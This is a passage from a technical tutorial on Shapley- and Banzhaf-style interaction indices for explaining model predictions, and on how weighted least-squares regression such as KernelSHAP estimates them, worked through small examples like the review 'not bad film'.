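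$$\text{FSI}(S) = I(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ t > \ell}} c_{s,t}\, I(T), \qquad c_{s,t} = (-1)^{\ell-s}\,\frac{s\,\binom{\ell}{s}\,\binom{t-1}{\ell}}{(\ell+s)\,\binom{t+\ell-1}{\ell+s}}$$

Here s and t are the numbers of features in S and T, and c is the share of I(T) that goes to S.

The negative shares make sense when we use the weights to make predictions. In the earlier example, the AND of three features, the output is 1 if all three are unmasked and 0 otherwise. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 with one feature unmasked, −1/6 − 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/6 with two, and 1 with all three. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0, 1/3 and 1. It is exactly right with one feature unmasked, but its error with two is twice Faith-Shap's. Over the six partly masked inputs, the squared errors sum to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

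Faith-Banzhaf is the corresponding best fit when all masked inputs count equally, including the fully masked and fully unmasked ones:

$$\text{FBI}(S) = I(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > \ell}} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|T|-|S|}\binom{|T|-|S|-1}{\ell-|S|}\, I(T)$$

It does not satisfy efficiency, so its terms may sum to slightly more or less than the network's output on the actual input. At the highest order ℓ, its weights equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index.

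### The indices at order two

The rules are easier to compare at ℓ = 2. The table shows how much of a Harsanyi interaction of order t ≥ 3 goes to each single feature and each pair it contains.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Single, pair at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction (SII) | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 0.25, 0.33 |
| Banzhaf interaction | (1/2)^(t−1) | (1/2)^(t−2) | 0.13, 0.25 |
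| 2-SII | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) | −0.25, 0.33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0, 0.17 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −0.20, 0.30 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −(t − 2)(1/2)^(t−1) | (1/2)^(t−2) | −0.25, 0.25 |

For t = 3, 2-SII and Faith-Shap both give −1/6 to each single feature and 1/2 to each pair. The two indices differ only if the network has interactions of order four or more, so they are identical for a three-word review.

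| Index | not | bad | film | not, bad | not, film | bad, film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, cut off at pairs | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction (SII) | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 2-SII and Faith-Shap | −1.33 | −3.33 | −0.33 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
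| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Faith-Banzhaf also has a constant term of 0.25, so it predicts 2.75 for the full review. Its predictions for all eight scores are off by exactly 0.25.

All the indices assign a strong interaction to "not" and "bad". The three used for a joint prediction of order two (four if we count 2-SII separately) also make "bad" clearly negative, which the Shapley value couldn't do. But opposite effects can cancel for pairs, just as they can for single features. The pair "bad" and "film" has an effect of −1 without "not" and +1 with it, which average to zero. Shapley-Taylor gives −0.33 because it weights the context without "not" twice as heavily.

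### Eleven workers

In larger examples, the indices can differ on whether two features help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people who can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair reduces the total by p units because the two may fail to cooperate. A group of s people therefore earns s − p·s(s − 1)/2, except that one person alone earns nothing. With p = 0.1, all eleven together earn 5.5.

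Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation should give each person a weight near 1 and each pair a weight near −0.1. Faith-Shap gives them 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, and the Shapley interaction index gives each person 0.5 and each pair 0.

The indices disagree because each uses different weights to average the discrete derivative of a pair, which depends only on how many other people are working. With no others, the two people earn 1.9 together and nothing separately, so the derivative is 1.9. With one other, it is 2.7 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.1. With two or more others, it is always −0.1.

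| Other people working | Derivative | Shapley-Taylor | SII | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.2% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 16.4% | 10% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 or more | −0.1 | 65.5% | 80% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| **Weight of the pair** | | **0.1** | **0** | **−0.091** | **−0.11** |

Each index's highest-order weights can be computed by drawing a number x between 0 and 1, unmasking each of the other features with probability x, and averaging the derivative over many such draws. SII draws x uniformly, while Banzhaf always uses x = 1/2. At ℓ = 2, Shapley-Taylor draws x with density 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to inputs with most features masked, and Faith-Shap uses density 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to inputs with about half of them masked.

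All of the averages are valid, since two people need each other when they start from nothing but get in each other's way when they join a crowd. Faith-Shap is much better, though, at predicting what a typical group earns. For five people, who earn 4, it predicts about 3.9, while 2-SII predicts 2.5 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 1. It does badly only for a person working alone, predicting 0.95 instead of 0. With p = 0.2, all eleven people together earn nothing and every Shapley-Taylor weight is zero, even though any group of two to ten makes a profit.

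The example favours Faith-Shap because the payoff makes an exception for a lone worker, the one case on which Shapley-Taylor bases its single weights. In Tsai and colleagues' other example, a family building wind turbines at falling cost, a lone member is again a special case. Faith-Shap gives pairs a weight of 0.07, while Shapley-Taylor gives them −0.29. Tsai and colleagues also list the workers' payoff among functions of order two, which can't be right, since the two indices would then agree on the pairs. The exception for a lone worker creates Harsanyi interactions of every order from two to eleven. The interaction among all eleven people is −11, twice the size of the largest payoff.

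### Choosing an index

SII is the natural choice for a question about one particular group when the weights don't need to add up to the output. Its value for "not" and "bad" is the same whether the explanation stops at pairs or includes larger groups. Adding up many SII values is misleading. For example, if the output is 1 when all ten features are unmasked and 0 otherwise, the 45 pair indices add up to 5.

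Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate k-SII with a network that predicts house prices in California. The Shapley values for a house in San Francisco show that its longitude and latitude both raise the predicted price. With 2-SII, the contribution of latitude nearly vanishes, and most of it moves to the interaction between latitude and longitude. This makes sense because houses are expensive at that exact location, not everywhere at that latitude.

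Shapley-Taylor has the simplest single weights, because each is just the change in output when we unmask that feature alone. Its advantage is clearest for a function like x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where it gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. 2-SII and Faith-Shap give each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* gives this single weight as 1 − c/3, but the paper's own formula yields 1 − c/6.) In the paper's experiment on film reviews, the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in score. For a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, with a pair weight that partly cancels the two single weights.

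The same work criticises SII for its treatment of majority votes. If the output is 1 when at least two of three features are unmasked and 0 otherwise, SII gives every pair 0, even though unmasking one feature alone doesn't change the output. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each feature 0. But Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each feature 1/3, because these weights predict the outputs better overall. A majority vote is all interaction if we care more about the effect of unmasking the first feature, and roughly additive if we care more about the effect of unmasking a typical one.

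Faith-Shap is the best choice when readers will use the weights to predict what happens if they remove other parts of the input. Tsai and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model they used to classify the opening sentences of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each had a negative weight, but the pair had a weight of +0.818.

Fumagalli and colleagues object that Faith-Shap's weights depend on ℓ, which makes explanations of different orders hard to relate to each other. For an AND of four features, each pair has a weight of 0.3 at ℓ = 2, −0.2 at ℓ = 3, and 0 at ℓ = 4, so a positive interaction turns negative and then disappears as the explanation becomes more detailed. The index they prefer, k-SII, also depends on ℓ. Its pair weights go from 0.33 to −0.17 to 0, although the underlying SII of each pair stays at 0.33. Shapley-Taylor's pair weights change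 less, from 0.17 at ℓ = 2 to 0 at ℓ = 3 and ℓ = 4.

Researchers also use Faith-Banzhaf, although it does not satisfy efficiency. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at order two for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The features are about 60 to 72 pieces of image and text, and the pairs of most interest are those of a word and a part of the picture.

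How much the choice of index matters depends on the network. Bordt and von Luxburg show that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Harsanyi interactions if there are no Harsanyi interactions above order ℓ. They also measured the average order of the interactions, weighted by size, in several kinds of classifier for tabular data, and found large differences. The averages for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar known cases, were among the highest. This classifier was often less accurate than a model with no interactions, and its decisions are easy to explain by showing those cases.

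## How weighted regression recovers the interaction weights

So far we have computed interaction weights by adding and subtracting the network's outputs. We can also find them by regression, choosing the weights so that their sums come as close as possible to the outputs. The Harsanyi interactions, the Shapley values, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf are all solutions to this problem. They differ only in which subsets may have a weight and how much each masked input counts. Suppose for now that we have run the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs.

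### The design matrix

The regression uses a design matrix, X, with one row for each masked input and one column for each subset that may have a weight. An entry is 1 if all the features in the column's subset are unmasked in that row, and 0 otherwise. For the review "not bad film", with every subset allowed, X has eight rows and eight columns. The table below shows X, followed by a column of the outputs that the regression is fitted to.

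| Unmasked | constant | n | b | f | nb | nf | bf | nbf | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| not, film | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| bad, film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
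| not, bad, film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The constant belongs to the empty subset, which has no features to mask. An explanation limited to single words uses the first four columns, and one that also includes pairs uses the first seven.

Let β(T) be the unknown weight of subset T. The prediction for a row is the sum of the weights whose columns contain a 1. Least squares chooses the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

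$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} \beta(T)\Bigr)^2$$

The number μ(S) is the kernel weight of the masked input, not an interaction weight. An error on a row with a kernel weight of 2 counts twice as much as the same error on a row with a kernel weight of 1. If all the kernel weights are positive and finite, the problem has exactly one solution, which Tsai and colleagues give in closed form:

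$$\beta = (X^{\top} W X)^{-1} X^{\top} W v$$

W is a diagonal matrix of the kernel weights, and v is the list of outputs. In the matrix XᵀWX, the entry for two subsets is the total kernel weight of the rows in which both subsets are fully unmasked. At the solution, for each column, the errors of the rows where it contains a 1, multiplied by their kernel weights, sum to zero. Otherwise we could reduce the total error by slightly changing that column's interaction weight.

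### With every subset allowed, the fit is exact

The eight-column table is triangular, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. Solving for the weights row by row is the same calculation as the recursion for the Harsanyi interactions, so the regression returns those interactions as its weights and matches every output exactly.

The kernel makes no difference here, because it only determines how much each error counts, and an exact fit has no errors. Tsai and colleagues prove in general that any positive weighting gives the Harsanyi interactions when ℓ = n. The weighting has to be positive because a kernel weight of zero on one row would leave only seven equations for eight unknowns, and many different sets of interaction weights would fit them perfectly.

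### Single features and the Shapley kernel

With only the constant and the single words, we have four weights for eight outputs, so some errors are unavoidable. The solution now depends on the kernel. To obtain the Shapley values, we use the Shapley kernel, which for a masked input with s unmasked features is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}, \qquad 1 \le s \le n-1$$

The formula looks arbitrary, but we can derive it by comparing two features, i and j. The solution's zero-sum property gives one equation for the column of i and another for the column of j. When we subtract one from the other, every row in which i and j are both masked or both unmasked drops out. The remaining rows unmask exactly one of the two, together with some set T of other features. They determine the difference between the weights of i and j:

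$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{\sum_{T} \mu(|T|+1)\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_{T} \mu(|T|+1)}$$

For the Shapley values, the difference is also an average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}). When we combine the terms for i and j in Shapley's formula, every possible size of T, from 0 to n − 2, counts equally. There are $\binom{n-2}{t}$ sets of size t, so each one must have a kernel weight proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{t}$. A row with s unmasked features has t = s − 1, so its kernel weight must be proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, which is n times the kernel above. Papers use both forms, and *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) shows that they differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the solution.

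In the review, replacing "bad" with "not" raises the score by 2 when "film" is masked (from −3 to −1) and by 3 when "film" is unmasked (from −4 to −1). The average increase is 2.5, which is the difference between the Shapley values of "not" (2.67) and "bad" (0.17).

The kernel gives the most weight to inputs that are almost completely masked or almost completely unmasked. The table shows this for ten features.

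| Unmasked features | Number of masked inputs | Kernel weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1000 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

An input with one unmasked feature gets 70 times the weight of an input with five, partly because there are only ten inputs with one unmasked feature and 252 with five. The totals in the last column are still uneven because inputs with closer to half their features unmasked allow more comparisons between a masked and an unmasked feature. An input with five unmasked features allows 25 comparisons, while an input with one allows nine. Multiplying the number of inputs, the comparisons each allows and the relative kernel weight gives 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 for one unmasked feature and 252 × 25 × 1/70 = 90 for five. *First-Order Efficiency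 for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives matrix formulas that lead to the same balance. Once we subtract the average of each row, each group of inputs with the same number of unmasked features contributes equally to the matrix that the regression inverts.

### Infinite weight at the two ends

Comparing features determines only the differences between the weights. The constant and the total come from the fully masked and fully unmasked inputs. The kernel formula divides by zero for both inputs, so the usual convention is to give them infinite weight, which means the fit must match their outputs exactly. Matching the fully masked input sets the constant to v(∅), and matching the fully unmasked input makes all the weights, including the constant, add up to v(N). The other weights therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is the efficiency property.

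Covert and Lee solve the problem with these two constraints built in:

$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

The entries of A and b are averages over partly masked inputs drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights. The entry of A for two features is the probability that both are unmasked. The entry of b for a feature is the average of v(S) − v(∅), where this difference counts as zero whenever the feature is masked. The vector **1** is a column of ones.

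With three features, the Shapley kernel gives all six partly masked inputs the same weight, so each word is unmasked with probability 1/2 and each pair of words with probability 1/6. The entries of b are 0 for "not" and −5/6 for both "bad" and "film". Without the constraint on the total, the solution would be A⁻¹b, which is 1 for "not" and −1.5 for each of the other words. These add up to −2, but the score of the full review is 3. The formula makes up the missing 5 points by adding 5/3 to each word, which gives the Shapley values 2.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The constraint therefore changes the value for "film" from clearly negative to slightly positive.

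Software often replaces infinity with a very large finite number. Lundberg and Lee argued informally that the result converges to the Shapley values as this number goes to infinity, and Fumagalli and colleagues later proved it.

We generally can't require more than two exact matches. If we also gave infinite weight to the inputs with a single unmasked word, the words would need weights of −1, −3 and 0. Those add up to −4, so the fit couldn't also match the full review. Tsai and colleagues therefore allow infinite weights only for the fully masked and fully unmasked inputs.

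### Adding the pairs

For Faith-Shap, we keep the Shapley kernel and both constraints, and add a column for every subset up to order ℓ. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the fit reproduces every output if the network has no Harsanyi interactions above order ℓ. In the review, the three-word interaction has a weight of 2 but no column when ℓ = 2, so the fit can't reproduce every output.

We can find the resulting errors before solving for the weights. The three-word interaction is defined by an alternating sum, with plus signs for the full review and the single words and minus signs for the rest. This sum is 2 for the network's outputs and 0 for the predictions, which contain no three-word term, so the errors (output minus prediction) have an alternating sum of 2. The full review and the empty input have no error, so the whole 2 must come from the other six inputs. These six have the same kernel weight,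 so the sum of squared errors is smallest when they contribute equally, which puts each of their predictions off by 1/3.

| Unmasked | Output | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1.33 | +0.33 |
| bad | −3 | −3.33 | +0.33 |
| film | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2.33 | −0.33 |
| not, film | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| bad, film | −4 | −3.67 | −0.33 |
| not, bad, film | 3 | 3 | 0 |

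The predictions are too low for the single words and too high for the pairs. The constant is 0, so the weights of the single words are their predictions, −1.33, −3.33 and −0.33. The weight of "not" and "bad" together is 2.33 + 1.33 + 3.33 = 7, and the other two pairs have weights of 1 and 0. These are the Faith-Shap weights we found earlier by redistributing the Harsanyi interactions.

The example also shows how a large weight acts as a constraint. If all eight inputs had the same kernel weight, each would have an error of 2/8 = 0.25. If the two ends had 100 times the weight of the others, their errors would shrink to about 0.003, while the errors at the other six inputs would grow to 0.332. As the end weights increase further, the errors at the ends approach 0 and the others approach 1/3.

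### Why only one kernel has all four properties

Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index with linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the dummy property. Tsai and colleagues show what the first three require of the regression. Linearity always holds, because the solution multiplies the network's outputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. Symmetry holds only if the kernel weight of a partly masked input depends only on its number of unmasked features. Efficiency holds only if the fully masked and fully unmasked inputs have infinite weight. This leaves n − 1 unknown kernel weights, one for each number of unmasked features from 1 to n − 1.

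If the same kernel is to work for every ℓ, we can find these numbers from the case ℓ = 1. In that case, by Shapley's theorem, only the Shapley values have the four properties. Our comparison of two features showed that only the Shapley kernel gives those values for every set function, so no other kernel can have all four properties.

We also need to check that the Shapley kernel has the dummy property when ℓ is greater than 1. Suppose that a feature d never changes the output. Each masked version of the other n − 1 features occurs twice, with d masked and with d unmasked, and both have the same output. Their kernel weights add up to a constant times the Shapley kernel for n − 1 features. The best fit that ignores d is therefore the same as if d didn't exist.

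Adding a column that contains d could improve this fit only if the column explained some of the remaining error. When s of the other features are unmasked, the copy in which d is also unmasked has a fraction s/(n − 1) of the combined kernel weight. The number s is the sum of the single-feature columns for those other features. Multiplying this sum by a column of order at most ℓ − 1 that omits d gives a sum of columns of order at most ℓ that also omit d. The fit already includes all of those columns, so they can't explain any of the remaining error, and every subset containing d gets a weight of zero.

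Most other kernels fail this test. Tsai and colleagues show that finite kernels with linearity, symmetry and the dummy property have only two free parameters: the share of the total kernel weight on inputs where a given feature is unmasked, and the share on inputs where a given pair is unmasked. For image networks, where lightly masked pictures may matter more, they give an example with up to 100 features. The full picture counts ten times as much as a picture with one feature masked, which counts nine times as much as a picture with two masked. Such a kernel does not satisfy efficiency, because no finite weight can guarantee an exact match for the full picture.

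### Equal weights and the Banzhaf versions

The simplest finite kernel gives all 2ⁿ masked inputs the same weight, including the fully masked and the unmasked input. Fitting single features with this kernel returns the Banzhaf values. For the review, these are 2.5 for "not" and 0 for the other words, with a constant of −1.75. The fit therefore predicts 0.75 for the full review, although its actual score is 3. The error is this large because the fit minimizes the total squared error over all eight inputs, and the full review is only one of them.

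If the regression also has columns for larger subsets, equal weighting gives Faith-Banzhaf. Tsai and colleagues also prove that, for three or more features, this is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and a version of the Banzhaf rule for merging features.

Hammer and Holzman studied the unweighted fit in 1992 as a way to approximate cooperative games, long before it was used for neural networks. Charnes and colleagues had already obtained the Shapley value from a weighted fit in 1988. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, interpret the kernel weight of a coalition as the probability that it forms. Equal weights correspond to tossing a fair coin to decide whether each player joins, and a biased coin gives unequal weights.

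Suppose we unmask each word with probability p and fit interactions up to order two. The weight of each pair is its average joint effect when the third word is unmasked with probability p. For "bad" and "film" this is −1 + 2p, which gives −0.8 when p is 0.1 and +0.8 when p is 0.9. Both weights are correct, because the joint effect of the two words depends on whether "not" is unmasked, and the kernel determines how often it is.

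To estimate weighted versions of the Shapley value, *FW-Shapley* (2025) deliberately multiplies the Shapley kernel by another factor that depends on the number of unmasked features.

### The columns matter as much as the kernel

We don't have to include every pair. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits all the single features and any chosen set of larger subsets, using the Shapley kernel and both constraints. If we think only "not" and "bad" interact, we can add a column for that pair alone. The table compares this fit with the others under the Shapley kernel. The last column gives the total squared error over the six partly masked inputs.

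| Subsets allowed | not | bad | film | not, bad | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single words | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | no column | 57.7 |
| single words, and "not" with "bad" | −1.08 | −3.58 | 0.17 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| single words and all pairs | −1.33 | −3.33 | −0.33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| all subsets | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Adding one column removes almost all of the error, which is strong evidence that this pair matters. It also changes the signs of the weights for "not" and "bad", although the network and its outputs are the same in every row. The pair's weight then falls from 7.5 to 7 to 6 as we add more columns, because the fit can now assign to other subsets effects that it had included in the pair's weight. We can't tell from 7.5 alone whether the pair has a large effect or is the best available substitute for several smaller ones, so to interpret an estimated weight we need to know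 which other subsets the fit included.

If we divide each interaction's weight equally among its members, each feature's total is its Shapley value, whichever interactions the fit includes. With a single pair column, "not" gets −1.08 + 7.5/2 = 2.67 and "bad" gets −3.58 + 7.5/2 = 0.17. With all pairs, "not" gets −1.33 + 7/2 + 1/2 = 2.67 again. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) proved this kind of result for fits up to orders two and three, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved it for any choice of larger subsets.

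The errors of the fit are also a set function, so each feature has a Shapley value in it. Every fit includes the single-feature columns, so the zero-sum property applies to those columns, and comparing any two features then shows that all features have the same Shapley value in the error function. The errors are zero for the empty set and the full set, so these equal values add up to zero, and each must be zero. The network's outputs are the sum of the predictions and the errors, and Shapley values are additive, so the predictions and the outputs have the same Shapley values even when the predictions are poor.

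### Fitting the residuals order by order

This scheme doesn't directly produce the Shapley interaction index (SII). A pair's SII is the same whatever the maximum order, but the weights in a joint fit change whenever we add columns that overlap with the old ones. It was unclear whether any regression could produce SII until Fumagalli and colleagues introduced KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits one order at a time.

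The method first fits the ordinary regression for single features, which gives the Shapley values. It then subtracts that regression's predictions from the outputs and fits the residuals, using one column for each pair of features and no other columns. An entry in these columns is −1/2 if exactly one of the two features is unmasked, and 0 otherwise. We used this rule earlier to improve the Shapley prediction for "bad film".

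For the review, the second step involves six residuals.

| Unmasked | Output | Shapley prediction | Residual | Fitted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 2.67 | −3.67 | −4 |
| bad, film | −4 | 0.33 | −4.33 | −4 |
| bad | −3 | 0.17 | −3.17 | −3.5 |
| not, film | −1 | 2.83 | −3.83 | −3.5 |
| film | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.5 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2.83 | −0.83 | −0.5 |

Leaving only "not" unmasked separates the same pairs as leaving only "bad" and "film" unmasked. Both inputs therefore get the same fitted residual, and with equal kernel weights the best fit is the average of their actual residuals, −4. The SII values of the two pairs that include "not" must then add up to 8. In the same way, the values for the pairs that include "bad" must add up to 7, and those for the pairs that include "film" must add up to 1. The only solution is 7 for "not" and "bad", 1 for "not" and "film", and 0 for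 "bad" and "film", which are the correct SII values.

With more features, the kernel also changes from one order to the next. For order k and a masked input with t unmasked features, it is

$$\mu_k(t) = \binom{n-2k}{t-k}^{-1}, \qquad k \le t \le n-k$$

and a very large number for all other values of t. Setting k = 1 gives the Shapley kernel. For pairs, the very large number applies to inputs with one feature unmasked or one feature masked, as well as to the two ends. It can't act as an exact constraint there, because such inputs come in opposite pairs that get the same fitted value but usually have different residuals, like the −3.67 and −4.33 in the table. What matters is the solution that the fit approaches as the number grows.

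Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for pairs this solution is the SII, provided there are at least four features. (With three, the formula gives no input an ordinary kernel weight, but the equal weights in our example work.) For order three and above, regression alone mishandles the nearly empty and nearly full inputs. The method therefore uses regression only for inputs with between k and n − k unmasked features, then computes the contribution of the others directly from the SII formula and adds it. The claim that this gives the exact index whenever n is at least 2k is a conjecture, supported by numerical checks. It depends on a second conjecture, which gives an explicit formula for the inverse matrix in the regression. The paper proves that formula for orders one and two, but both conjectures still appear to be open for higher orders.

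Fumagalli and colleagues also tried a shortcut that fits all the orders in a single regression with the Shapley kernel. It doesn't converge to the SII for pairs or larger groups but, to their surprise, it returned the exact Shapley values for single features. The equal-shares result from Fumagalli, Witter and Musco explains both findings. The shortcut's columns can produce exactly the same predictions as Faith-Shap's columns, so its best fit is the Faith-Shap polynomial, and the coefficients it returns are the SIIs of that polynomial instead of those of the network. The polynomial and the network have the same Shapley values, but their SIIs for pairs can differ. For an AND of four features, fitting one order at a time gives each pair its SII of 0.33, while the single regression up to order two gives each pair the Faith-Shap weight of 0.30.

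## Estimating the weights from a sample of masked inputs

The exact regression requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ masked inputs, or about 10³⁰ runs for 100 features. In practice, we run the network on a sample of perhaps a few thousand masked inputs and fit the same polynomial to those outputs.

The number of times we can run the network limits the order of the explanation. With 100 features, a fit up to order two has 5,051 unknown weights: the constant, 100 for the single features and 4,950 for the pairs. Order three adds another 161,700. Without further assumptions, we need at least as many masked inputs as unknowns, so order two is feasible for a fast network, while order three takes more than 166,000 runs for a single explanation. The regression also becomes slow. According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, the solving time grows with the number of masked inputs times the square of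 the number of unknowns. Going from order two to order three multiplies the unknowns by 33, so if the sample grows in proportion, solving takes about 36,000 times as long.

### The procedure

A mask is a choice of which features to hide. To estimate the weights up to order ℓ, we do the following:

1. Run the network on the original input and on the fully masked input, which gives v(N) and v(∅).
2. Draw m other masks at random from some distribution p, and run the network on each masked input.
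3. Build the design matrix, with rows only for the drawn masks.
4. Fix the constant at v(∅), and require the other weights to add up to v(N) − v(∅).
5. Solve the least-squares problem under these constraints.
6. Compare the predictions with the network's outputs for some masks that the fit did not use.

The problem in step 5 is

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\mu(S_k)}{p(S_k)}\Bigl(v(S_k) - \sum_{T \subseteq S_k,\ |T| \le \ell} \beta(T)\Bigr)^2$$

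where S₁, …, S_m are the sets of features that the drawn masks leave visible. With ℓ = 1 and the Shapley kernel, this is KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values.

The easiest way to impose the constraint on the total is to eliminate one unknown. If only the single words in the review "not bad film" have weights, and those weights must sum to 3, then the weight of "film" is 3 minus the weights of "not" and "bad", which leaves two unknowns.

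Step 6 matters because a fit can match its own sample perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose we draw only two masks, one that leaves only "not" visible and one that leaves only "bad" visible. The fit gives these words weights of −1 and −3, so "film" has to get 7, although its Shapley value is 0.17. The fit matches the network's output exactly on both masks, but one more run with "film" alone shows that it is wrong, because it predicts 7 and the network returns 0.

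### Using the kernel only once

We can draw masks with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights μ and weight their squared errors equally, as Tsai and colleagues do for Faith-Shap. Or we can draw masks from another distribution p and multiply each squared error by μ/p. Weighting by μ/p covers both cases, because μ/p is constant when p is proportional to μ.

If the masks are drawn by the kernel, weighting the errors by the kernel again is a mistake, because it squares the kernel. The estimates then converge to the wrong weights, so a larger sample doesn't help. With ten features, a mask that leaves one feature visible counts 4,900 times as much as a mask that leaves five visible, instead of 70 times.

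This distorts the Shapley values. When we swap one feature for another, the correct kernel gives equal weight to every possible number of other visible features. With ten features, swaps with the other eight all masked or all visible should therefore get two ninths of the total weight, or 22%. The squared kernel gives them 84%.

### Repeated masks and leverage scores

We draw a mask according to the kernel by first drawing the number of visible features and then choosing the features themselves at random. Many draws repeat earlier masks. With ten features, 1,000 draws yield only about 410 different masks, because about 390 of the draws fall on the 20 masks with one or nine visible features. A repeated mask doesn't require another run of the network, but it adds no information.

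KernelSHAP normally keeps each distinct mask once and weights it by the number of times it was sampled. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, argue that these counts depend partly on chance. Two masks with the same number of visible features should have equal weight, but one may have been sampled three times and the other once. They replace the counts with fixed weights. Their best variant needed 5% to 50% fewer masks than KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library to reach the same accuracy, though they tested it only on Shapley values for tabular data.

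Sampling without replacement avoids repeats. If the budget is large enough to cover every mask with a given number of visible features, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco run the network on all of them instead of a random subset. We then have to divide each mask's kernel weight by its probability of being in the sample, which is 1 for masks we were certain to include.

We can also draw masks from a better distribution than the kernel. The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much the fit's prediction for that row would move if the row's output changed. Rows with high scores are the most important to sample. For a fit with single features, Musco and Witter showed that drawing by leverage score means choosing every number of visible features equally often. With ten features, masks with one or nine visible features then get 22% of the draws instead of 39%, and masks with five get 11%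 instead of 7%. We correct for this change in the regression by weighting each squared error by 1/(s(n − s)), where s is the number of visible features. The correction is mild, with weights between 1/25 and 1/9 for ten features.

If masks are sampled by leverage score and their number grows slightly faster than the number of unknowns, then with high probability the fit's total error over all 2ⁿ masked inputs is close to the smallest possible. This guarantee covers the predictions as a whole, so an individual weight can still be far off. The scores have no simple formula for higher orders, but Fumagalli, Witter and Musco saw little difference between orders in practice and recommend using the single-feature scores throughout.

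### Pairing each mask with its complement

For each mask we draw, we also run the network with its complement, which hides the visible features and reveals the hidden ones. This simple change often improves the estimates more than any of the refinements above.

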